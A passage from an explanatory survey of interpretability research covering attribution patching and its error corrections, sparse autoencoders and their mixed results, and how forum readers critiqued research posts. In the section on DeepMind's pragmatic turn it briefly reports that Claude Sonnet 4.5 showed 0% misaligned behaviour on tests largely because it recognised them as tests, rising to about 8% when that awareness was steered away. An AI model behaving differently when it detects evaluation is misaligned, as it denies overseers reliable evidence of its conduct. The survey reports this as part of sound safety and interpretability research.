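They called the method with both fixes AtP\*. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than every alternative they tried, including patching components in random subsets or fixed blocks, and AtP\* needed even less. AtP\* was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so it doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another.

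The team also devised a way to estimate how large an effect AtP\* could have missed. The method sets aside the highest-ranked components and repeatedly patches random subsets of the rest, changing all the components in a subset at once. For each component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average of those that don't, which should differ if the component has a large effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a confidence level such as 99%. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up when components change together, which is a weaker assumption than linearity.

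Based on these results, they recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, the attention fix alone for attention heads over many prompts, and the plain method for neurons over many prompts. For whole layers they suggest ordinary activation patching, which is practical because there are few layers to test. They studied one family of models and judged how well the method ranked components, not how accurately it estimated each effect's size.

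### How it scores on benchmarks

By 2025 researchers could compare circuit-finding methods on a shared benchmark, MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), which doesn't depend on circuits that people found by hand. It keeps a proposed circuit intact, replaces all other activations with corrupted ones, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. A circuit's faithfulness is 0 if it scores the same as the model with everything corrupted, and 1 if it scores the same as the whole model. If those two scores are logit differences of −5 and 5, a circuit with a logit difference of 4 has a faithfulness of 0.9.

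MIB measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. It reports the average faithfulness, where higher is better, and faithfulness's average distance from 1, where lower is better. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark. It lists results for direct patching of every edge on only three combinations of model and task, and the table gives the first score for those three.

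| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct patching of edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs instead of using a single point. For the third row of the earlier table, the average slope at scores of −5, −3, −1 and 1 gives an estimate of 3.56, close to the true 3.51. The hybrid ensemble, one of the competition entries, averages three versions of EAP with a slower method that learns which edges to remove.

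EAP-IG was better than plain EAP at finding edges that help the model perform well, with a better first score in all 11 combinations of language model and task. Its advantage was less clear on the second score, where it did better in four combinations, worse in three and the same in four. Plain EAP's distances ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits, so it also finds faithful circuits on these tasks.

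Direct patching scored worse than EAP-IG in two of the three columns, which suggests that errors in the estimates are not the only obstacle to finding good circuits. Direct patching measures each edge's effect while the rest of the model works normally. The benchmark corrupts most of the model at once, so interactions between edges matter, and separate measurements can't capture them.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used EAP-IG to make a large-scale comparison of circuits computationally feasible. *RelP* (2025) proposed a variant of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. But *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied why models make mistakes with balanced brackets, found that edge attribution patching and similar approximations didn't produce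 reasonably faithful circuits. It used activation patching instead and saved computation by testing only attention heads.

### Where the error comes from

Benchmarks of whole circuits don't show how accurate each estimate is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this directly and traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, not in the component being patched. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so fixes that consider only the component will miss much of the error.

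They proposed adding the next term of the Taylor approximation. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the metric, the corrected estimate is

$$\nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

A second backward pass gives the extra term without computing all of $H$. For a large change, we can also split the correction into steps and measure the slope and curvature again at each one. In the third row of the attention example, one correction raises the estimate only from 0.08 to 0.39, while five steps give 3.68, slightly above the true value of 3.51.

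The table shows the average error for the five components (such as attention heads or neurons) with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
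| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the names task except in Pythia 410M, where the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots. It barely helps on factual recall, where errors of about half the range remain. This may be partly because the corrupted factual-recall prompts contained a random token, a much cruder change than swapping a name. But the greater-than prompts also contained a random token, and the correction worked on them, so something about factual recall probably makes correction harder too.

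Zhang and Wang also report a false negative on the names task. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked seventh in importance according to real patches but only 27th according to attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Their warning score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, correctly flagged this head. At the recommended threshold on Pythia 410M, the score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of its warnings were false alarms. The score can also miss errors entirely. In the second row of the attention example, the curvature at the starting point is zero, so the score would be zero even though the estimate is four times too large.

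Another approach is to use a few real patches to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that most errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for all the neurons they had not tested. They used the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In models of 9 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 11 to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

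The estimates improve mainly for less important neurons. In the Gemma tests, both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so researchers who only want those can check the top of the list, as Nanda originally suggested. Learning from earlier prompts was less dependable. It reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task, probably because the earlier measurements were concentrated on components with large estimates, which were not representative.

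## Sparse autoencoders: interim reports, replications and negative results

Attribution patching can rank every neuron in a model by importance, but many neurons have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. From late 2022, researchers tried to split activations into more meaningful parts with sparse autoencoders. They posted much of this work on the forums in formats that conferences seldom publish, including an interim report, several replications, and a team's explanation of why it was moving on to other work.

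### What a sparse autoencoder does

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If each feature is a direction that combines many neurons, each neuron takes part in many features. The problem is to recover these directions from the activations without knowing what the features are or how many exist.

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into strengths $f_i$ for a large number of candidate features. The decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, which together make up the dictionary:

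$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The directions must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

In the earlier example of superposition, a happy text and a question about a cat both produced the activations (1, 1). Suppose the dictionary contains "cat" as (1, 0), "question" as (0, 1) and "happy", scaled to length 1, as (0.71, 0.71). Rebuilding (1, 1) from "cat" and "question" takes strengths of 1 and 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. Rebuilding it from "happy" alone takes a strength of 1.41, which gives a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, so the penalty favours "happy". This is the right choice if features rarely occur together, but it misidentifies the text when it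 really is a question about a cat.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. For example, to rebuild the number 2 from one feature with $\lambda = 1$, the autoencoder minimises $(2-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1.5$.

### The interim report

In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They started with artificial data whose true features they knew. For the features, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and they made each data point by adding up about five of them with random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

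To score a dictionary, they found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, t_g),$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_G$ are the true directions and MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity. With $\lambda$ between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. The result mildly surprised the team, because an autoencoder can also rebuild data well from the wrong directions. Theirs did so when the penalty was too low.

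The true features of a language model are unknown, so the team looked for indirect signs that a dictionary had found them. In the artificial data, dead features, which never fire, appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed best when the smaller one was the right size, since only dictionaries that find the true features have to match. Neither sign was clear in a language model with 31 million parameters. There were no dead features even in a dictionary of 102,400 features, and the average similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. The report lists seven possible reasons, including too little training, noise in the activations, and features that are not single directions.

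Sharkey later added a retrospective in the comments. He suspected that the autoencoders for the language model had been undertrained, and regretted dividing the penalty by the size of the dictionary. The division weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows, which probably explains much of the report's finding that larger dictionaries need a higher $\lambda$. A reader had suspected something similar at the time. Sharkey also regretted giving an estimate of more than 100,000 features. The report had called the evidence for it very weak, but he thought many people had read too much into the number.

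*A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* followed in April 2023. In a tiny model with 64 neurons in the layer studied, the results looked much more like those from the artificial data. The team very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label, such as one that fired on the full stop after "Mr".

### Two papers from one line of work

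Conjecture's code was proprietary, but *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a forum post from June 2023, reproduced the result on artificial data and released code that anyone could use. According to Bricken and colleagues, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben partially replicated the report. Smith then found features in a six-layer language model, including one for dollar signs in mathematical formulas. Cunningham had a language model write and test explanations of the features, and found the features substantially more interpretable than neurons.

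This became an ICLR paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), with Sharkey as supervisor. According to its abstract, a scalable, unsupervised method can "resolve superposition in language models", a much bolder claim than any in the interim report. Features that are easier to explain than neurons are good evidence of progress, but they don't show that the dictionary is complete or that its features are the ones the model uses.

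Anthropic was also working on this problem. Trenton Bricken had commented on the interim report before it appeared. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic's team thanked Sharkey and colleagues for their comments and used their similarity score. At the time, the team found sparse autoencoders more fragile than older forms of dictionary learning, and was not yet persuaded that such methods revealed anything more fundamental than "a convenient lens".

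By October, Bricken and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Artificially raising a feature's activation made the model write the matching kind of text. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally got from the MLP.

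"Towards Monosemanticity" also found that features split as the dictionary grew. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. The third was puzzling until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes to readable text. A feature like that is hard to dismiss as an accident, but splitting also makes it doubtful that a model has one correct number of features.

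Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. A member of the other team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's dictionary learning to ours* (2023) that the two projects were a form of replication of each other. Sharkey guessed that the interim report had saved the field 0.1 to 4 months. That modest estimate seems plausible given how much Anthropic was already doing.

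### Nanda's replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its paper and published their replies beneath it. Nanda's reply summarized a replication, which he posted in full as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He used a public one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and trained dictionaries of 16,384 features in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. He also released the trained autoencoders, rough code and a tutorial.

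The core results held up in Nanda's replication. Six of the first eight features he examined seemed interpretable, excluding a group that almost never fired. The reconstruction preserved 92% of the MLP's benefit, but this measure makes any method look better than it is, since replacing every activation with its average scored 25%. Nanda also disclosed a bug that had let the lengths of the decoder's directions drift from 1 and might have affected other results.

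About 60% of the features, which Nanda had set aside, fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of their encoder weights pointed in the same direction. An autoencoder trained from a different random start learned the same direction, which suggested to Nanda that it reflected something real in the transformer. When he prevented an autoencoder from using that direction, its rare features shared a new one.

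A reader proposed that these features would eventually stop firing. The penalty pushes a useless feature to fire as seldom as possible, which it does best by pointing away from nearly all the data. That direction depends on the data, so every training run should find roughly the same one, even though it represents nothing. Nanda found this persuasive, though it fits less well with his observation that the rare features had begun to fire slightly more often late in training. At Anthropic, Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024) considered the shared direction in their work on features that die during training, because rare features used up most of the capacity of very wide autoencoders.

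### Errors that do too much damage

The standard measure of reconstruction error is distance, which weights all directions equally, but errors in some directions affect the rest of the network more than others. If later layers use only the first of two activations, an error of (1, 0) changes the output, while an equally long error of (0, 1) has no effect.

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (March 2024), Gurnee tested whether this matters in practice. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap was smaller for autoencoders trained on attention outputs, and absent in some layers. Gurnee could not explain the gap, but he ruled out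 the shrinkage of feature strengths as its cause. Lowering an autoencoder's reconstruction error might therefore not make it more faithful to the model.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites Gurnee's post as the closest earlier work and supports the view that the errors are systematic. About half of the error vector could be predicted linearly from the original activation. Larger autoencoders also had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding features may not be enough to remove the errors.

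Researchers could also test sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT, where they already knew which features to look for. A forum post from March 2024 reported in its title that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board features. Linear probes could read nearly the whole board from the same kind of model, so directions for those features did exist.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals. The goal appeared in a forum update of early results, replications and failures that did not meet the team's bar for a paper. A year later, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the same team, reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a much simpler method.

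The team wanted a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). Some prompts only looked harmful, such as one that asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The team expected a probe that used only a few interpretable features not to depend on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on the new prompts.

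The baseline was a linear probe on the residual stream, scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on unseen prompts of the same kinds and 0.999 on new kinds. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the baseline on the new kinds of prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

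Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The team could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from poor autoencoders and how much from harmful intent not being a simple combination of a few concepts.

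The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two groups, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the data before the main comparison. The fix helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed.

A result from one task is weak evidence, and the team said it would not have changed course because of it alone. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and also found no consistent advantage. They noted that few others had published negative results. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they called their findings substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. Promising gains had repeatedly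 disappeared when they searched hard for a strong baseline. AxBench had reported similarly discouraging results for steering. Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

### The defence

One reader objected that the test was unfair to autoencoders. With clean labelled data for a concept, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool, while an autoencoder's features contain less information than the activations they came from. The model's own concept might also differ slightly from the labelled one, in which case an autoencoder that found the model's version would score worse on this test but explain the model better. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse.

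That is a good objection to treating the result as settling whether the features are real. It is a weaker objection to the team's practical conclusion, because people who want to detect harmful requests can usually collect labelled examples.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, defended sparse autoencoders for cases where researchers lack the labelled data to isolate a concept. In earlier work, he and colleagues removed gender-related features from a classifier that wrongly relied on gender, without any labelled data that separated gender from the intended task. Marks acknowledged that deleting certain words also worked well there, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems. He also agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation should be disappointed. He had always hoped that a vague understanding would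 be enough to be useful.

### A change of approach, and the position in 2026

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first. The team also said it had made a tactical mistake in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how well they traded reconstruction against sparsity, since nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for their usefulness.

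Its main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on existing tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a steering vector for that awareness raised the rate to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much like those in Turner's first experiments, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. Google DeepMind still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them to extract a hidden goal from a model, and to find that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or place.

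*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that this approach selects for whatever beats a simple baseline rather than for what produces understanding, and that the aim of beating baselines will displace the aim of understanding. DeepMind would presumably reply that understanding can also be tested, by predicting what a model will do. It had already given an example of such a test, in which researchers try to uncover a hidden goal that others have trained into a model.

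Older measures of autoencoder quality have done poorly when tested. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that autoencoders often got similar scores on trained models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues ran a related check in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights. When they read the resulting features themselves, they could see that most either were single words or made little sense. Automated scores have replaced this kind of reading, but they can miss the difference between trained and random models.

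Sharkey's suspicion about undertraining now has more support. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) used the interim report's similarity score to compare autoencoders trained from different random starts, including some on a transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. On that transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same order. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries in 2022 may therefore have come from stopping training too early, though even the dictionaries trained for longer were well short of identical.

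## How readers and referees checked the posts

Sharkey posted his second thoughts about the interim report in its comment section. Comments were the most visible of several checks on forum posts. Colleagues read drafts, readers reran code and voted, moderators chose posts to feature, and a year or more later the community reviewed the posts it remembered. Conference referees read the posts that later became papers. Only the referees were obliged to check anything, and the other groups mostly found errors that someone happened to care about.

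### Readers who saw a draft

Turner's team thanked 19 people for feedback and ideas on the GPT-2-XL post, including Olah, Nanda and Chan. Some of the contributions are visible in the text. Aryan Bhatt, for example, stated the main result compactly. If $f$ stands for the layers before the addition and $g$ for the layers after it, then

$$g\big(f(x) + f(\text{Love}) - f(\text{Hate})\big)$$

resembles the ordinary output $g(f(x))$ but is more loving. Put this way, the claim is easy to test, because the same difference has to work for many different inputs $x$. Separately, Grietzer checked the settings, a sensible precaution when a team has tried many settings and shows the examples that worked.

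People who read a draft as a favour are good at making it clearer, but they may not ask whether the idea is new. Two of the 19 draft readers supported the finished post in its comments. Thomas Kwa called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, though he later ranked another technique higher. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator, defended it against its first serious critic. The first version showed no sign that any of the 19 had asked for a fuller comparison with the closest academic work.

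### A dispute about related work

That critic was Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. He asked for more thorough related-work sections in posts like this one and noted that empirical papers usually discuss ten or more earlier works. He had spent some minutes looking for a mention of a December 2022 paper on task vectors by Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, and had found one sentence about it in a footnote.

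To make a task vector, a researcher fine-tunes a model on some task and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Adding a multiple of the result to the original weights $\theta$ strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta)$$

Task-vector arithmetic has the same form as activation addition, but it changes a model's weights instead of its activations. The task-vector paper had already reported that subtracting a vector made a model's text less toxic, which was one of the uses Turner's team later tested for activation addition.

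Part of the complaint was mistaken, because a break in the formatting made the related-work section appear to end early and Hendrycks thought it mentioned only two papers. Habryka counted about ten, and Turner later put the number at 14. When another reader pointed out the break, Hendrycks accepted the correction but kept the rest of his criticism. He said that most of the works after the break were much older and that the most similar recent one still had only a sentence. He also asked what it implied about the forum's readers that they were so impressed by this post when researchers outside their community had already published something similar.

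A reader replied that the two methods were quite different, since a task vector takes many backward passes over a lot of data while an activation vector takes a few forward passes on two short prompts. Hendrycks agreed that activation vectors were more efficient and asked whether they performed worse. Another comment in the thread conceded that a referee could reasonably ask for a direct test, for example on toxicity. Habryka argued that Hendrycks's own papers often gave each piece of related work no more than half a sentence. Hendrycks answered that the right amount of discussion depends on how close the other work is, and that he had once given half a paper to comparisons with two rival methods.

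Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who comments as jsteinhardt, then took Hendrycks's side. He could not tell whether the method was basically the same as task vectors, and assumed that it was. He also thought that other experts had stopped raising such points, largely because of responses like the ones Hendrycks was getting. Steinhardt had complained before that most forum posts did not cite earlier work, so he could not tell whether an author had a new idea, was explaining a known one better, or was reinventing it. He therefore read almost none of them. His comments are only weak evidence of what other experts did, but the experts who had left could not be counted.

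Turner replied that the work was very different from the task-vector paper, and offered a clearer paragraph saying so. He added that he had written the related-work section with Steinhardt's earlier complaint in mind.

### Were the ideas already known?

Steinhardt then spent about an hour on a longer, more generous comment. He called the post more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong, but objected to its claim that activation additions were "a new way of interacting with LLMs". He saw them as one combination of three familiar choices: whether to learn a direction or get it by averaging, whether to edit activations or weights, and whether to work with images or text. Vision researchers in particular had steered models with activation vectors for years.

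He described averaging as more or less one step of gradient descent. A linear probe shows what this means. Take equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whose activations have the averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. A probe that starts with all its weights at zero gives every example a probability of one half. If its training minimises the average negative log probability of the right labels, one step of size $\eta$ changes its weights to

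$$w = \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

which points in exactly the same direction as the averaged steering vector. Later steps change the direction, though, and methods that learn a steering vector usually train it on the model's output instead of on labels. The choice has mattered in practice, since the trained vector beat the averaged difference on AxBench.

The distinction between weights and activations is also less sharp than Turner's reply suggested. Adding one fixed vector at every position is the same as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output, and biases are weights. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), in a version prepared for ICLR 2025, describes steering vectors as acting like "virtual bias terms". The paper's method is not exactly equivalent to changing a bias, because it adds vectors only at the first few positions, and a task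 vector can change every weight in the model. But Steinhardt was right that steering vectors and task vectors are closely related.

The table separates the points that rewriting could settle from those that needed an experiment.

| Objection | What happened |
|---|---|
| The post cited too few papers | The count was wrong, and Turner repaired the layout |
| Its relation to task vectors was unclear | Turner added a paragraph on weights, activations and fine-tuning |
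| It overstated its novelty | A passage limited the claim to steering without optimisation, but the broader wording stayed |
| Task vectors might control a model better | Needed an experiment, which nobody ran in the thread |
| Editing weights might work just as well as editing activations | Needed an experiment, which nobody ran in the thread |

Turner thanked Steinhardt and said the comment would probably improve both the post and the coming paper. Later changes to the paper fit that prediction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) say in the abstract of a 2024 revision that past work learned steering vectors, whereas theirs come directly from pairs of prompts. The ICLR version opens its survey of earlier work with the vision research. It also includes a table that classifies methods by how they obtain a vector and whether they edit weights or activations, which is close to how Steinhardt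 had described the field. Task vectors have their own cell in that table but don't appear in the tables of results, so the experiment Hendrycks wanted is still missing there.

Turner and colleagues answered Hendrycks's general question about performance when they compared their method with others, and it came last on the abusive /pol/ messages. Hendrycks had miscounted the references, but he had identified the most important missing test eighteen months before the team withdrew its state-of-the-art claim. More of the thread was about the references than about that test.

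Participants also disagreed about what standard the post should meet. One thought it silly to hold a forum to a journal's standard. Another suggested treating a post like a journal submission, with the comments as referees' reports. That would work well if somebody had to decide whether the author's reply was adequate, but nobody on a forum does. Anthropic avoids some of the confusion by asking readers to treat its informal research notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The GPT-2-XL post included no such request, and its appendices and statistics made it look a lot like a paper.

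### Comments that came with a test

Readers were most useful when they ran experiments. The team had published notebooks that reproduced the examples, although the one for GPT-2-XL needed a paid account. One reader improved on a failed experiment by getting GPT-2 small to write French-looking text, and shared a short notebook too. Turner then tried the method on the larger model in the same thread. The notebook added 56 vectors at once. The method still worked when each vector was multiplied by 0.8, but not by 0.5. Turner concluded that nobody had yet made a model switch to French and keep making sense.

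Another reader doubted that subtracting "Hate" from "Love" was necessary. The team's software already removed the average from everything the model writes to the residual stream, and the reader thought this would remove any constant the subtraction was meant to cancel. In a blind test on themselves, the reader judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, a difference well within chance. They judged each more coherent 13 times.

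Turner pointed out that this centring changes nothing in the model's computation. GPT-2 subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry before using the vector, so (1, 3) and (6, 8) both become (−1, 1) whether or not the software centres them first. The reader agreed and withdrew the explanation. But the blind test, which didn't depend on that explanation, still gave no sign that the subtraction helped at that strength. Turner had seen a benefit with other prompts early on but had no experiment to cite.

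A comment by Dan Braun on the first maze post led to a fuller re-analysis. The team had used several distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and interpreted the sign of each coefficient. Braun warned that the signs can mislead when the distances are correlated. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal, $3x_1 - 2x_2$ predicts nearly the same thing as $x_1$ alone, so a regression can give $x_2$ a meaningless negative coefficient.

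Grietzer and Turner's re-analysis found a correlation of 0.886 between the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance. A standard warning measure, the variance inflation factor, is $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of one variable's variation that the others can predict. Using just these two distances gives

$$\frac{1}{1-0.886^2} \approx 4.65,$$

and anything above 4 is a reason for concern. After many more regressions, the team dropped the fourth distance, which it had already suspected of being an artifact. It remained unsure about the straight-line distance to the cheese, because leaving that out made no difference on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Braun's comment took a few sentences and corrected a type of error that a team can easily miss when its results look sensible.

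Readers also caught some simpler mistakes. In the modular addition post, Nanda wrote that test loss stayed "low" during memorisation, and a reader pointed out that it should be "high". In the first glitch token post, Rumbelow and Watkins called a statement on OpenAI's website plainly untrue, but readers established that it was about a different kind of model. Readers also found the usernames in the code for the r/counting leaderboard. One reader reproduced the substituted words in ChatGPT but not the insults, and asked whether the insults had come from GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins had recorded their examples from a GPT-3 model.

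### A mistaken objection, withdrawn after five months

Comments could also add errors. One reader of the modular addition post argued briefly that sudden generalisation is an artifact of AdamW, the optimiser Nanda had used. In the reader's toy model, each of 100 training examples has its own weight, $w_i$, and all of them share another weight, $b$. The model gets example $i$ right when $w_i + b = 1$. Setting every $w_i$ to 1 amounts to memorising, and setting $b$ to 1 amounts to learning the rule.

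With ordinary gradient descent from zero, $b$ grows 100 times as fast as each $w_i$, because it affects every example, and training ends with $b$ at about 0.99. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so all 101 weights grow at the same speed and reach one half together. The reader argued that weight decay would then slowly shrink the $w_i$ while $b$ grew to replace them, and that this would look like grokking.

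The reader withdrew the argument in January 2023, five months after the post. The same rescaling that makes the weights grow together also makes them resist weight decay equally, so the balance between them doesn't shift. In a simulation using all the data at each step, as Nanda's training did, $b$ behaved exactly like the other weights. With random batches of ten examples, the memorising weights ended up smaller, but they were smaller from the start, so there was still no delayed jump.

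The retraction removed an objection to Nanda's account but did not show that other training rules would produce grokking. It also shows a weakness of comments as a record, because the retracted argument is clear and plausible, and anyone who read the thread in the first five months would have seen it without the correction.

### Forecasts and prediction markets

Turner's team collected forecasts from people who had not yet seen the results. About a week before the first maze post, Turner published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under the username TurnTrout. It describes the network and asks readers to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a linear probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. This was a loose form of preregistration,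 in which researchers commit to their questions in advance so that they can't later choose the ones that worked.

The answers show that some of the findings were hard to predict. One question was whether hand-editing a small share of the activations could send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes. One reader, who had already talked with the team about its results, put the chance that this was impossible at 75%, while another put it at 7%. The team later steered the mouse with a single activation, 0.003% of those in the layer, but this worked reliably only in the upper right of the maze, so it is unclear which reader was right. The second reader also refused to give probabilities for questions about what the team "will conclude", and told the team to conclude what it wanted. That was a fair criticism, because a forecast of the researchers' judgement is a poor test of the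 experiment.

For the language-model work, Martin Randall set up markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. An appendix to the GPT-2-XL post settled all but one of them. The market on how the method would work in larger models stayed open, and Turner wished more people would trade in it. A price set by a few traders reflects little more than their opinions.

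In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude, steered to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner then went back to his January 2023 forecast, which had given the technique a 60% chance, and claimed credit for having been "extremely prescient". The forecast proves that he took the idea seriously very early, but it is modest evidence of foresight, because a 60% forecast that comes true favours the forecaster over a coin toss by only 1.2 to 1. Written forecasts help counter hindsight bias, including readers' feeling that a result was obvious all along, but they don't help find bugs or missing baselines.

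### Votes, curation and the annual review

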